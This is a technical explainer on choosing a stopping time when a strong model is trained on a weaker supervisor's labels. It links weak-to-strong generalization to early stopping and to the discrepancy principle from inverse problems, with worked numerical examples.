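# When to stop training a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels

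## Training on a weak supervisor's labels, and why the stopping point matters

Weak-to-strong training teaches a capable machine-learning model, the student, with labels from a less capable supervisor, which may be a smaller model or a person. The supervisor answers a set of questions, some of them wrongly, and the student trains on those answers, called weak labels. The student often becomes more accurate than its supervisor. With too much training, though, it can begin to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, so its accuracy depends a good deal on when training stops.

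Researchers are interested in the method because people may be unable to check the work of future AI systems. Today's language models are shaped largely by human ratings. People choose the better of two answers, and developers train the model to produce answers like the ones they chose. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No reviewer could reliably judge whether such code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Developers could still train on reviewers' judgments, but some of those judgments would be wrong and nobody would know which.

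Burns and colleagues studied this with existing models by putting a small model in the human's place. They first fine-tuned the small model on correct answers, called the ground truth. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. They then had the small model label new examples and fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. To see how well the large model could do at best, they also fine-tuned it separately on the ground truth. They ran the experiment on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and the human preference data behind ChatGPT. The student outperformed its supervisor in almost every combination of model sizes.

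The usual explanation for why a student outperforms its supervisor, even though training rewards it for matching the supervisor, is that the student already has most of what it needs. A model that can write complicated code probably also has some internal representation of whether code does what the user wanted, and the weak labels only have to bring that out. Burns and colleagues cautioned that this may not fully carry over to human supervisors. Future models will probably have very good representations of human behaviour, including human error, which could make it easier for them to simply imitate their supervisors than it was for the models in the experiments.

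### Measuring the gain

The standard score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Here "student" is the student's accuracy after training on weak labels, and "ceiling" is the same model's accuracy after training on ground truth. Suppose the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 72% and the ceiling is 80%. The gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is 20 points, and the student has closed 12 of them, so PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 1 would mean that the student reached the same accuracy with weak labels as with correct ones.

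With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 and GPT-4 as the student, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half the performance gap on the language tasks, but usually only about a tenth on the ChatGPT preference data. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 on a pair of small open models after a week of work, and nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then raised it to 0.97 in five days. The copies' best method gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. During the search, each copy could submit an idea to a server and get back a PGR score. The overseer of a superhuman model would lack this guidance, because computing PGR requires the ground truth.

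### Training steps and early stopping

Training proceeds in small steps. Each step compares the model's predictions on a batch of examples with the labels, then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the mismatch. The training loss measures this mismatch. An epoch is one full pass through the training examples.

The training loss tends to fall throughout training because the procedure minimises it, so a falling loss is little evidence of how well the model will do on new examples. Practitioners therefore hold back some labelled examples as a validation set and check the model against them periodically, typically after each epoch. Early stopping means ending the run once the validation score no longer improves. The number of epochs to wait for an improvement is called the patience. Early stopping is more a rule of thumb than a theorem, and Prechelt noted in *Early Stopping*, a classic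 guide to the technique, that people usually choose the exact criterion ad hoc.

Early stopping is especially appealing when some labels are wrong. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, from the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, reports that neural networks tend to fit the correctly labelled examples first and the mislabelled ones only later, so a model stopped in between has learned the pattern without the errors. Early stopping helps little when the labels are clean and the classes are clearly separable.

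In weak-to-strong training, a student can stop too early or too late. A student that stops immediately has learned nothing about the task. If it guesses on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, it scores 50%, which is a PGR of −0.5 in the example above. If it instead trains on unlimited weak labels until it matches the supervisor on every question, it scores 60%, the same as the supervisor, and its PGR is 0. So if a student is ever better than its supervisor but eventually imitates it perfectly, its performance peaks partway through training. This peak is called the oracle stopping time because only someone with the ground truth can find it.

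Both conditions matter, and real runs use finite data and rarely last many epochs. But Burns and colleagues pointed out that the decline can begin in the first epoch. Ordinary overfitting means memorising particular training examples, which usually takes repeated passes, whereas a student can learn the supervisor's pattern of errors from examples it sees only once.

### Three curves

Three quantities change over such a run, and it is easy to mistake one for another:

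- agreement with the weak labels, which an overseer can measure;
- accuracy against ground truth, which the overseer cares about and cannot measure;
- agreement with the supervisor's mistakes, meaning the share of the wrong weak labels that the student reproduces.

This example uses invented numbers, but the arithmetic holds for any case with two possible answers. The supervisor labels 100 fresh yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong.

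| | Midway through training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Student agrees where the supervisor is right (of 60) | 54 | 58 |
| Student agrees where the supervisor is wrong (of 40) | 22 | 34 |
| Agreement with the weak labels | 76% | 92% |
| Accuracy against ground truth | 72% | 64% |
| PGR | 0.6 | 0.2 |

With only two possible answers, a student that disagrees with a wrong label must be right. The student is therefore right on 54 + 18 = 72 questions midway through training and on 58 + 6 = 64 late in training. Agreement rises by 16 points while accuracy falls by 8. The discrepancy comes entirely from the 40 questions that the supervisor got wrong, where each mistake the student copies adds a point to agreement and subtracts one from accuracy.

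### Why held-out weak labels mislead

An overseer without ground truth can hold back some of the weak labels as a validation set. In the table, the score on that set rises from 76% to 92%, so an overseer relying on it keeps training while the student gets worse. In experiments on language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that using ground truth to decide when to stop, which they called cheating, gave a PGR 10 percentage points higher than using weak labels.

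There is a serious case for noisy validation sets all the same. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved that they are reliable if the errors depend only on the true class of an example, and if the correct label remains the most common one within each class. The simplest case shows why. Let a coin-like process flip 40% of the labels, paying no attention to the question. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, gave the general formula, which for two classes and this noise rate becomes

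$$\text{noisy accuracy} = 0.4 + 0.2 \times \text{true accuracy}.$$

A student with a true accuracy of 72% scores 54.4% on the noisy set, and one at 64% scores 52.8%. The noisy curve is much flatter than the true one, so the validation set has to be larger, but the two curves peak at the same point in training.

Toner and Storkey also proved that only uniform, symmetric noise of this type carries such a guarantee for every set of models and every dataset. Their experimental results were better than the theory guarantees. Across ten noisy datasets and six loss functions, stopping on noisy labels did as well as stopping on clean ones, within the uncertainty, in 93% of the settings. It failed when the noise was not "class-preserving", meaning that for some inputs the correct label was no longer the most likely one. For example, if a labeller calls wolves dogs more often than it calls them wolves,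 adding more noisy validation data will not correct the error.

A weak model fails this condition badly. It normally gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question, so wherever it is wrong, the most likely label is the wrong one. The failure also shows in how often students agree with their supervisors. Under the conditions of Chen and colleagues, no classifier can agree with fresh noisy labels more often than those labels are correct, which would be 60% of the time in the example. But Burns and colleagues found that their students' agreement with the supervisor on test questions was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Random errors cannot produce that result, so the supervisors' errors must have followed patterns, some of which the students learned.

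Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, found the same problem with labels from weak sources such as heuristic rules. When they used a weakly labelled validation set to choose training settings, including when to stop, on eight language datasets, the resulting models barely beat the weak labels and did no better than models with randomly chosen settings. With a correctly labelled validation set, every method they tried beat the weak labels. The parallel is loose because heuristic rules differ from small language models, but a student can learn errors that follow a rule.

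### A dictionary between two fields

An overseer who has only the questions, the weak labels and the student itself must still decide when to stop training. Mathematicians who work on inverse problems have long faced a similar question. An inverse problem asks for an unknown cause behind indirect and noisy data, such as the sharp scene behind a blurred and grainy photograph. Many methods build up the answer step by step, recovering the large shapes first and finer detail later. If the method runs for too long, it reproduces the grain along with the detail. The answer therefore improves and then gets worse, a pattern called semi-convergence. *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle* (2026) describes the classical remedy as interrupting the method after it has recovered the stable part of the signal and before it fits the amplified noise. There are precise rules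 for choosing when to stop, and the best known requires the size of the noise.

To borrow these rules one needs a translation:

| Inverse problem | Weak-to-strong training |
|---|---|
| Noisy data | Weak labels |
| Noise | The supervisor's errors |
| Noise level, written δ | How wrong the weak labels are, e.g. a 40% error rate |
| Residual | Disagreement between the student and the weak labels |
| True solution | The ground-truth function, which gives the correct answer to every question |
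| Iteration | Training step |

Most of this is not new. In *Learning from Examples as an Inverse Problem*, De Vito, Rosasco and colleagues (2005) worked out a formal correspondence between inverse problems and learning in general. (They used "residual" for the distance from the exact data. In the table it means the distance from the noisy data, the only one an overseer can measure.) One obstacle they listed was that the nature of the noise δ is unclear in learning. They resolved this by tying δ to the number of training examples, so that more data meant less noise. This doesn't work for a weak supervisor's errors, because more labels from the same supervisor contain the same kinds of mistakes and give the student more chances to learn them.

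The dictionary is therefore a hypothesis to test, and it could fail in several places. The rise and fall may not happen at all. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, but a fifth of the training set was cars with random labels. Small and shallow networks got worse as they memorised the cars, while large, deep ones were most accurate after they had fitted every random label. Random labels are a gentler test than a supervisor's patterned errors, but the result is a reason not to assume that a strong student must eventually get worse. Theory is divided as well. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) has one regime in which the student's advantage appears through early stopping, but early stopping is generally not strictly necessary in its finite-sample setting. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for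 Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) includes a case in which the student trains to convergence.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes the student's gain as limited to a window of training. The window opens as the student learns the target and closes as it learns the supervisor's errors. It falls at different times for different targets, so a task that mixes several targets may have no single stopping time that suits them all.

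The entry for δ looks the shakiest, because an error rate treats all errors alike. Li and Cai (2026) proved in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that, for a broad class of simple students, a supervisor's value depends on the errors that remain after the student's learning process filters some out. Two supervisors with the same error rate can therefore leave the same student with quite different amounts of error, and a stopping rule based only on that rate can't distinguish them.

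## Semi-convergence: approaching the truth and then leaving it

In an inverse problem, how much harm noise does depends on its direction as well as its size. In the earlier example of the blurred and grainy photograph, blur replaces each point of the scene with an average over its surroundings. This barely affects gradual changes in brightness, such as a sky that darkens towards the horizon, but it nearly erases fine stripes, because each average includes about as many light stripes as dark ones.

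Suppose the blur leaves a pattern of stripes with a hundredth of its original contrast. To restore the stripes, software must multiply their contrast by 100. But the grain also contains a little of the same pattern, and the software magnifies that just as much. Even a little grain can spoil the result. When *Iterative Methods at Lower Precision* (2022) tested deblurring in low-precision arithmetic on a picture of the Hubble telescope, 0.1% noise made little difference, while 1% noise covered the background with artefacts.

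Mathematicians call such problems ill-posed. Following Jacques Hadamard, they call a problem well-posed if it has exactly one solution for any data and that solution changes continuously with the data. Deblurring mainly violates the last condition, since a tiny change in the picture can produce a huge change in the restored scene. Researchers long ignored ill-posed problems because they believed that better measurements would always fix them, according to *Regularization Methods for Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (Kirisits, Mejri and colleagues, 2026). Most inverse problems in practice, including those in medical imaging, turned out to be ill-posed.

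For a linear process such as blurring, the data are *b* = *Ax* + *e*, where *x* is the true scene, *A* is the blur and *e* is the noise. The singular value decomposition breaks the scene into separate patterns, and *A* shrinks or stretches each pattern by its own factor, called its singular value, σ. The stripes above have σ = 0.01. Undoing the blur means dividing by σ, so noise of size *e* in a pattern becomes an error of size *e*/σ in the solution.

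There is usually no clear gap between the large singular values and the tiny ones, so one can't just discard a tiny group. *GMRES Methods for Tomographic Reconstruction with an Unmatched Back Projector* (Hansen, Hayami and Morikuni, 2021) deals with X-ray scans, where the aim is to reconstruct the inside of an object from the rays that pass through it. The singular values in such problems shrink gradually towards zero, with no gap.

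### Landweber iteration

Instead of dividing by σ in one go, one can approach the answer in small steps. Louis Landweber proposed the standard method for ill-posed problems in 1951:

$$x_k = x_{k-1} + \gamma A^{\mathsf T}(b - Ax_{k-1})$$

The bracket is the residual, the part of the data that the current solution fails to reproduce. The transpose $A^{\mathsf T}$ converts this residual into a correction to the solution, and γ is the step size. This is ordinary gradient descent on the squared residual, so it is closely related to how people train neural networks. Landweber proved that the sequence converges when the data are exact. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (Clason, 2021) recounts that, for other data, he wrote only that it "may give useful successive approximations".

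The patterns do not interact, so it is enough to follow one of them. If *b* now stands for the data in a pattern with singular value σ, each step turns $x_{k-1}$ into $(1-\gamma\sigma^2)x_{k-1} + \gamma\sigma b$. Starting from zero, this adds up to

$$x_k = \left[1-(1-\gamma\sigma^2)^k\right]\frac{b}{\sigma}.$$

The factor *b*/σ is what full inversion would give. The square bracket is the filter factor, the fraction of the full inversion that the method has carried out by step *k*. With a small enough step size (γσ² below 1 for every pattern), it climbs from 0 towards 1, quickly where σ is large and slowly where σ is small. A pattern with a singular value ten times smaller needs roughly a hundred times as many steps. Vio, Bardsley and Wamsteker, in *Least-Squares methods with Poissonian noise*, wrote out the same filter for blurred astronomical images. It explains why coarse features in those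 images come back before fine ones.

Substituting *b* = σ*x* + *e* gives the error in each pattern:

$$x_k - x = -(1-\gamma\sigma^2)^k x + \left[1-(1-\gamma\sigma^2)^k\right]\frac{e}{\sigma}$$

Thao and Miśkowicz (2025), in *Bandlimited signal reconstruction from orthogonally-projected data*, use this split, with a step size of 1, to explain why stopping early helps. At every step, the part of the signal that the method has yet to learn shrinks, and the amplified noise grows towards *e*/σ.

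The noise does not ruin the solution from the start because the noise term is initially about *k*γσ*e*, which is smaller for small σ. Noise therefore does the least damage at first in the patterns where it will eventually do the most. For a period, the method has learned most of the signal but not yet the worst of the noise.

### A worked example

Let *A* multiply the first component of the solution by 1 and the second by 0.1. The true solution is (1, 0) and the noise is (0, 0.1), so the data are (1, 0.1). The iteration starts at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.5.

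After *k* steps the first component is 1 − 0.5^*k*, which rapidly approaches its true value of 1. The second component is 1 − 0.995^*k*. Its true value is 0, so its entire value is noise. It grows slowly but also approaches 1, because full inversion turns the noise of 0.1 into 0.1/0.1 = 1.

| Step | Solution | Error | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | 1.005 |
| 1 | (0.500, 0.005) | 0.500 | 0.510 |
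| 3 | (0.875, 0.015) | 0.126 | 0.159 |
| 6 | (0.984, 0.030) | 0.0335 | 0.098 |
| 30 | (1.000, 0.140) | 0.140 | 0.086 |
| 100 | (1.000, 0.394) | 0.394 | 0.061 |
| 1,000 | (1.000, 0.993) | 0.993 | 0.0007 |

Here the error is the distance from the true solution, and the residual is the length of *b* − *Ax*. The error shows semi-convergence. It reaches its minimum at step 6 and is almost back where it started by step 1,000, although the solution then reproduces the data nearly perfectly.

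The residual falls throughout, with nothing to mark the point where the error starts rising. But it drops below the size of the noise, 0.1, at step 6, which is the discrepancy principle's signal to stop.

The error curve is also lopsided. Stopping three steps early, at step 3, raises the error about as much as stopping 21 steps late. This asymmetry comes from the difference in speed between the two components here, and may not hold in other cases.

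Clason proved two facts about Landweber iteration that hold well beyond this example. The residual shrinks at every step until it reaches zero, and the error is guaranteed to fall as long as the residual is more than twice the noise level. In the table, that guarantee covers the first three steps, but the error keeps falling for three more, so the guarantee is rather conservative.

### Wrong causes and wrong answers

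This example doesn't fully carry over to weak-to-strong training, because the table measures error in the hidden cause, *x*, while a student's accuracy depends on its answers, which correspond to *Ax*. Multiplying by *A* shrinks the second component again, which cancels the amplification.

In the example, the error measured on the answers still starts at 1. It falls to about 0.005 at step 9, three steps later than before, and then climbs to 0.1, exactly the size of the noise. The pattern is the same as before, but the final error is much smaller. A student that fits its labels completely ends up only as wrong as the labels on the questions they cover. Deblurring failures, in which grain overwhelms the whole picture, are therefore a poor guide to how badly an overtrained student will do, though they are a better guide to the order in which things go wrong.

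### Real reconstructions

The same curve appears in practical imaging problems, but the minimum comes at very different points. In *Out-of-focus Blur* (2017), the error of a restored photograph reached its minimum of 8.22% after around 50 iterations of the conjugate gradient method, a faster relative of Landweber iteration. With further iterations, the noise grew and the picture deteriorated.

*A multi-level preconditioned Krylov method* (2013) compares three algorithms on the same simulated X-ray scan with 1% noise. A method from Landweber's family gave its best result after 3,000 iterations, a standard Krylov method (the class that includes conjugate gradients) after 100, and an accelerated version after 14. A good stopping point for one algorithm is therefore no guide to a good one for another, and the same is presumably true of students trained with different optimisers or learning rates.

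However, the error curve can be quite flat around its minimum. Hansen and colleagues found this in simulated scans with 0.3% added noise, where a rule that stopped somewhat early gave only slightly more error than the minimum.

### The oracle balance

With thousands of patterns instead of two, the best time to stop is roughly when the total amplified noise has grown as large as the part of the signal still missing. *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle* gives a formula for this. The paper studies stochastic gradient descent, which uses one randomly chosen observation per step, but the average path of that method is Landweber iteration. The formula has four ingredients:

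- *t* is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the step size;
- δ is the noise level, here a bound on the root-mean-square noise per observation;
- *r* describes how strongly the signal favours patterns that the method learns early, with a larger *r* meaning a stronger preference;
- ρ bounds the size of the signal once one has allowed for that preference.

Let λ be σ² divided by the number of observations. The paper assumes that what the method has to learn in each pattern is λ^*r* times some coefficient, and that the vector of these coefficients has length at most ρ.

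After time *t*, the missing signal in a pattern is at most λ^*r* *e*^(−λ*t*) times its coefficient, where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms. This factor is largest at λ = *r*/*t*, because the method has already fitted most of the signal in patterns with larger λ, and patterns with smaller λ contain little signal. Substituting λ = *r*/*t* shows that the missing signal is at most a constant times ρ*t*^(−*r*).

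For the noise, the filter factor divided by √λ can never exceed √*t*, so the amplified noise is at most δ√*t*. Setting the two equal gives

$$\rho t^{-r} = \delta\sqrt t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \left(\frac{\rho}{\delta}\right)^{2/(2r+1)}.$$

With ρ = 1, δ = 0.01 and *r* = 1/2, the two sides balance at *t* = 100, where each equals 0.1. If the data are ten times cleaner, training should last ten times longer, and the error falls to about 0.03. If the noise stays at 0.01 but the signal is simpler, with more of it in the early patterns (*r* = 1), the balance shifts to about *t* = 22 and the error falls to 0.046. Training should therefore stop earlier when the data are noisier or the signal is simpler.

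The formula gives only the order of magnitude of the stopping step. But the paper shows that if the noise can be as unfavourable as its size allows, and some pattern has λ close to 1/*t*, no method can improve on this error by more than a constant factor.

Because ρ and *r* describe the true solution, which one is still trying to find, this is an oracle time in the same sense as before. An overseer who knew the supervisor's error rate would have something like δ but would still lack ρ and *r*.

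### When stopping early works

Semi-convergence depends on the signal lying mainly in patterns the method learns early and the noise causing harm in patterns it learns late. A standard way to express this in inverse problems is the discrete Picard condition. Hansen and colleagues explain that the noise-free data must, on average, fade faster than the singular values. The signal in the late patterns then stays modest even after division by the singular value σ.

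Sensor grain typically adds about the same amount of noise to every pattern, early and late. The noise does its harm in the late patterns because dividing by σ magnifies it there.

If the noise in the worked example were in the first component, the method would learn it as fast as the signal, and stopping early could not separate them. Signal in a pattern learned late causes a different problem. Let the true solution be (0, 1), so the noise-free data are (0, 0.1). If the noise is (0, −0.1), it cancels the signal exactly, and the iteration stays at zero. If the noise is (0, 0.1), the second component rises slowly from 0 to 2 and passes the correct value around step 138. Stopping there would give an excellent answer, but only by luck, because nothing in the data distinguishes the half that is signal from the half that is noise.

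Semi-convergence has little theory behind it outside the simplest methods. Vio and colleagues note that it has been rigorously proved for only a limited number of algorithms, and that the case for the others rests mainly on years of practical success. Hansen and colleagues likewise relied mostly on numerical experiments for their own method. Training a neural student resembles Landweber iteration even less, so any claim that it acts as this kind of filter needs separate evidence.

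### Memorising and benign overfitting

In semi-convergence, the late steps of Landweber iteration pick up a pattern that runs through the whole dataset, which is different from memorising individual training examples. The two should also look different in weak-to-strong training. A student that memorises comes to agree more with the labels it trained on than with fresh labels from the same supervisor. A student that learns the supervisor's pattern of errors increasingly agrees with both kinds of label.

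Memorised errors can still do harm if they affect a model's other predictions, so knowing only that a model has stored some wrong labels reveals very little. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) distinguishes the information a model stores from the information it expresses in its predictions. It studies interpolators, which are models that fit every training label exactly, and its experiments include boosting, which builds a predictor by adding many simple models one after another. Under label noise, the information that the models expressed closely tracked their test error during training. Stopping early and taking smaller steps cut the excess error to a fifth of what the original unstopped procedure gave.

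A model can sometimes fit all the noise in its training data and still predict well, which statisticians call benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) shows when this happens for linear models. The model needs many more parameters than examples, and the data typically needs a long tail of patterns whose strengths decline slowly. The model can then fit a wrong label through tiny adjustments in many directions, which barely affect its prediction for a new input. In the inverse problems in *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle*, the strengths decline faster than benign overfitting usually allows.

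Stopping early may be better even where overfitting is benign. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová point out that benign overfitting concerns how good the model is at the end of training, so the model may still have been better at some earlier point. For the standard problem of telling apart two overlapping clouds of points, *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026) shows that, in some regimes, classifiers that fit every label need exponentially more examples to match the accuracy of gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time.

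Benign overfitting is also less reassuring for a supervisor's errors than for random ones. A student can fit random errors along directions that barely affect its other predictions, but once it has learned a pattern of errors, it will repeat them on new questions of the same kind.

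## The discrepancy principle: stop when the misfit equals the noise

The oracle stopping time depends on the size and smoothness of the true solution, which nobody knows in advance. The discrepancy principle, which Vladimir Morozov proposed in 1966, gets by without either. It needs only the residual, which anyone can compute, and the noise level δ. Jahn and Jin (2020), in *On the Discrepancy Principle for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, state it in its usual form: stop at the first step *k* for which

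$$\|b - Ax_k\| \le \tau\delta.$$

Here δ is the length of the noise vector, or an upper bound on it, and τ is a fixed safety factor above 1.

The threshold comes from the residual of the true solution, which is exactly the noise *e*, with length δ, because *b* = *Ax* + *e*. A candidate with a smaller residual fits the data better than the true solution does, and it can only do that by reproducing some of the noise. But many wrong solutions also have a residual of length δ, so a residual of that size doesn't show that the method has found the true solution. The rule relies on the order in which the iteration fits patterns.

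The safety factor allows for noise that no solution can reproduce, which may arise, for example, when there are more observations than unknowns. The residual then flattens out, possibly just below δ, so reaching a threshold of exactly δ could take a very long time.

### Why the error falls until the rule stops the run

The error falls at first because the residual is mostly missing signal, so a correction based on it mostly points the right way. Write $d_k = b - Ax_k$ for the residual vector. A Landweber step adds $\gamma A^{\mathsf T}d_k$ to the solution, and $A(x_k - x) = e - d_k$. Expanding the square gives

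$$\|x_{k+1}-x\|^2 - \|x_k-x\|^2 = 2\gamma\langle e-d_k,\,d_k\rangle + \gamma^2\|A^{\mathsf T}d_k\|^2.$$

The noise can contribute at most $2\gamma\delta\|d_k\|$ to the right-hand side, and the last term is at most $\gamma^2\|A\|^2\|d_k\|^2$, where ‖*A*‖ is the largest singular value. The whole change is therefore at most

$$\gamma\|d_k\|\left[2\delta - (2-\gamma\|A\|^2)\|d_k\|\right].$$

This is negative as long as the residual exceeds 2δ/(2 − γ‖*A*‖²). When γ‖*A*‖² = 1, this threshold is twice the noise level, as in Clason's proof. As the steps get smaller, the threshold approaches δ.

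In the two-component example, γ‖*A*‖² is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, so the error must fall while the residual is above 0.133, as it is for the first four steps.

Hämarik, Kangro and colleagues (2014), in *Monotonicity of error of regularized solution and its use for parameter choice*, based a stopping rule on a slightly sharper version of this calculation. Their monotone error rule continues as long as the data and δ guarantee that the next step is an improvement. In the example, it stops at step 5. It never stops later than the discrepancy principle with τ = 1, and the two rules coincide when the steps become infinitely small.

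### What "order-optimal" means

An error that falls until the rule stops the run could still be a large error. The stronger claim for the discrepancy principle is that it is order-optimal: its error is at most a constant times the smallest error that any method could guarantee for noise of size δ and solutions of the same smoothness. In the notation of the oracle balance, where ρ bounds the size of the signal and *r* its smoothness, the guarantee is

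$$\text{error} \le C\,\rho^{1/(2r+1)}\,\delta^{2r/(2r+1)}.$$

The rule achieves this without being told ρ or *r*, and a bound from *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle* shows how. After training time *t*, the missing signal contributes at most a constant times ρ*t*^(−(*r*+1/2)) to the residual, and the noise contributes at most δ. The residual must therefore be below τδ once the signal's share has shrunk to (τ − 1)δ. Solving for *t* gives

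$$t = \left(\frac{c_r}{\tau-1}\right)^{2/(2r+1)}\left(\frac{\rho}{\delta}\right)^{2/(2r+1)}.$$

The second factor is the oracle time, so the rule stops no later than a fixed multiple of it, whatever the value of ρ. For *r* = 1/2 the constant *c*ᵣ is about 0.37, and with τ = 1.1 the multiple is about 3.7. If the oracle time is 100, the rule stops by 368. The rule may also stop before the oracle time, but then the small residual and the smoothness of the solution together limit how much signal is still missing.

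Order-optimality does not limit the size of *C*. In the paper's simulations, Landweber iteration stopped by this rule had 1.4 to 1.7 times its lowest error in one design and 1.8 to 5 times in a harder one. In these stress tests, about 94% of the noise was impossible for any solution to reproduce, so most of the threshold allowed for noise that training could not fit.

### When the noise level is wrong

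The rule is only as good as the δ one gives it. In the two-component example the true noise level is 0.1 and the lowest possible error is 0.034, at step 6. With τ = 1.1 the rule does the following:

| δ given to the rule | Stops at step | Error in the solution | Error in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 5 | 0.040 | 0.031 |
| 0.08 | 26 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
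| 0.05 | 120 | 0.45 | 0.045 |

With the correct noise level δ, the rule stops one step early and loses little. Underestimating δ increases the error in the solution much more than overestimating it. Doubling δ raises the error to 0.13, while halving it raises the error to 0.45. Even setting δ a fifth too low raises the error about as much as doubling it.

This happens because the residual flattens once the method has learned the first component. The residual is then almost entirely noise in the second component, and the method can reduce it further only by fitting that noise. The method therefore reaches a threshold slightly above the noise in a few steps but takes dozens to reach one slightly below it.

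Understating δ can also do more damage than overstating it. If δ is far too high, the rule stops at step 0 and the error stays at its starting value, which is 1 here. If δ is too low, the error has no such limit. For example, if the second singular value is 0.01 instead of 0.1 and δ is understated as 0.05, the rule runs for about 12,000 steps and stops with an error of 4.5. Hämarik and Raus (2004), in *On the choice of the regularization parameter for solving self-adjoint ill-posed problems*, state more generally that once the actual noise exceeds the threshold τδ, the error can be arbitrarily large, however slight the understatement. A safety factor of 1.1 therefore protects only against understating δ by up to about 9%.

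They also proposed a rule that needs only a rough estimate of the noise. It uses δ to set a latest permissible step, then picks the step up to that point where a weighted version of the residual is smallest. They proved that the solution converges to the true one as δ shrinks, provided the ratio of the actual noise to the assumed noise stays bounded. The solution therefore still converges if the assumed level is too low by a constant factor, though an understatement may still increase the error at any given noise level.

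The discussion so far concerns error in the hidden cause. The error in the answers is closer to what matters for a student, and the last column of the table shows that its asymmetry is the opposite. Halving δ gives an error of 0.045, and doubling it gives 0.13. Understating δ slightly helps, because the answers keep improving for a few steps after the solution has started to get worse. Understating it further does only limited damage, since these answers never end up worse than the data. The warning against understating δ therefore shouldn't be applied to students without checking which error it refers to.

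### Random noise makes the residual unreliable

So far we have treated the noise as a fixed vector of known length. But measurement noise is usually random, so its length varies from one dataset to the next, even if we know its distribution exactly.

Suppose the data contain *D* patterns, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation δ. The squared length of the noise has mean *D*δ² and standard deviation √(2*D*) δ². For *D* = 10,000 and δ = 1, the mean is 10,000 and the standard deviation is about 141, or 1.4% of the mean. Near the best stopping point, the signal that remains to be learned can be smaller than this fluctuation.

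The simplest method to analyse is the truncated singular value decomposition, which fully restores the first *m* patterns and leaves the others at zero. Each restored pattern removes about 1 unit of noise from the squared residual, so after *m* patterns the squared residual is about 10,000 − *m*, plus the signal still missing. It reaches 10,000 when the missing signal equals *m*, which is also the amount of noise fitted. On average, a threshold of *D*δ² therefore balances these two kinds of error in the answers.

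If the noise is 141 units larger than average, the method has to fit at least 141 patterns before the squared residual falls to 10,000. It overshoots by at most 14% if the best choice was 1,000 patterns, but fits about seven times as many patterns as it should if the best choice was 20. When the noise is smaller than average, the rule stops too early and leaves up to 141 units of extra signal unlearned.

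Blanchard, Hoffmann and Reiß (2017), in *Early stopping for statistical inverse problems via truncated SVD estimation*, proved that if the best number of patterns is far below √*D* (here 100), no rule that uses only the patterns restored so far and the size of the residual can reliably come within a constant factor of the best error. For solutions that need at least about √*D* patterns, the simple threshold does as well, up to a constant, as methods that use all the data.

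The proof compares two possible solutions that agree on the early patterns. The first has little signal in the later patterns and the second has more, but the difference is too small to detect among the fluctuations in the residual. A rule that stops early enough for the first will therefore often stop too early for the second. A rule that uses only the early patterns, without the residual, is even worse off because it has no information about how much signal lies further on.

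To get around this, Blanchard and colleagues suggest computing at least about √*D* log *D* patterns before testing the residual. If the rule then stops immediately, the best number is probably smaller, and one can use a conventional selection method to choose among the candidates already computed. For *D* = 10,000, that means computing roughly 900 patterns instead of all 10,000.

*Optimal adaptation for early stopping in statistical inverse problems* (Blanchard, Hoffmann and Reiß, 2017) extends the positive result to Landweber iteration and related methods. The recommended threshold for the squared residual is *D*δ², with deviations of at most the order of √*D* δ². That tolerance leaves almost no room for a safety factor. In the example, τ = 1.1 would raise the threshold to 12,100, and the rule could stop with about 2,100 units of signal unlearned.

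How accurately must one know the noise level, then? Hucker and Reiß (2024), in *Early stopping for conjugate gradients in statistical inverse problems*, give a bound that answers this for the conjugate gradient method. The expected squared error in the answers is at most a constant times

$$\text{best error bound} + \delta^2\sqrt D + |\kappa - \delta^2D|,$$

where κ is the threshold for the squared residual. The second term comes from random fluctuation and the third from misjudging the noise. With *D* = 10,000 and δ = 1, fluctuation contributes 100, and so does a 1% mistake in the noise variance. A 10% mistake contributes 1,000. In large problems a merely decent estimate of the noise can therefore cost far more than the randomness does. The bound also treats mistakes in either direction alike, unlike the error in the solution in the table.

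### Smoothing the residual

Most of the fluctuation comes from late patterns, which are numerous and contain mainly noise. One remedy is to give them less weight when measuring the residual. *Smoothed residual stopping for statistical inverse problems via truncated SVD estimation* (Stankewitz, 2019) does this by multiplying each pattern's residual by the pattern's singular value raised to a power α. Setting α = 0 gives the ordinary residual, and a larger α gives the late patterns less weight.

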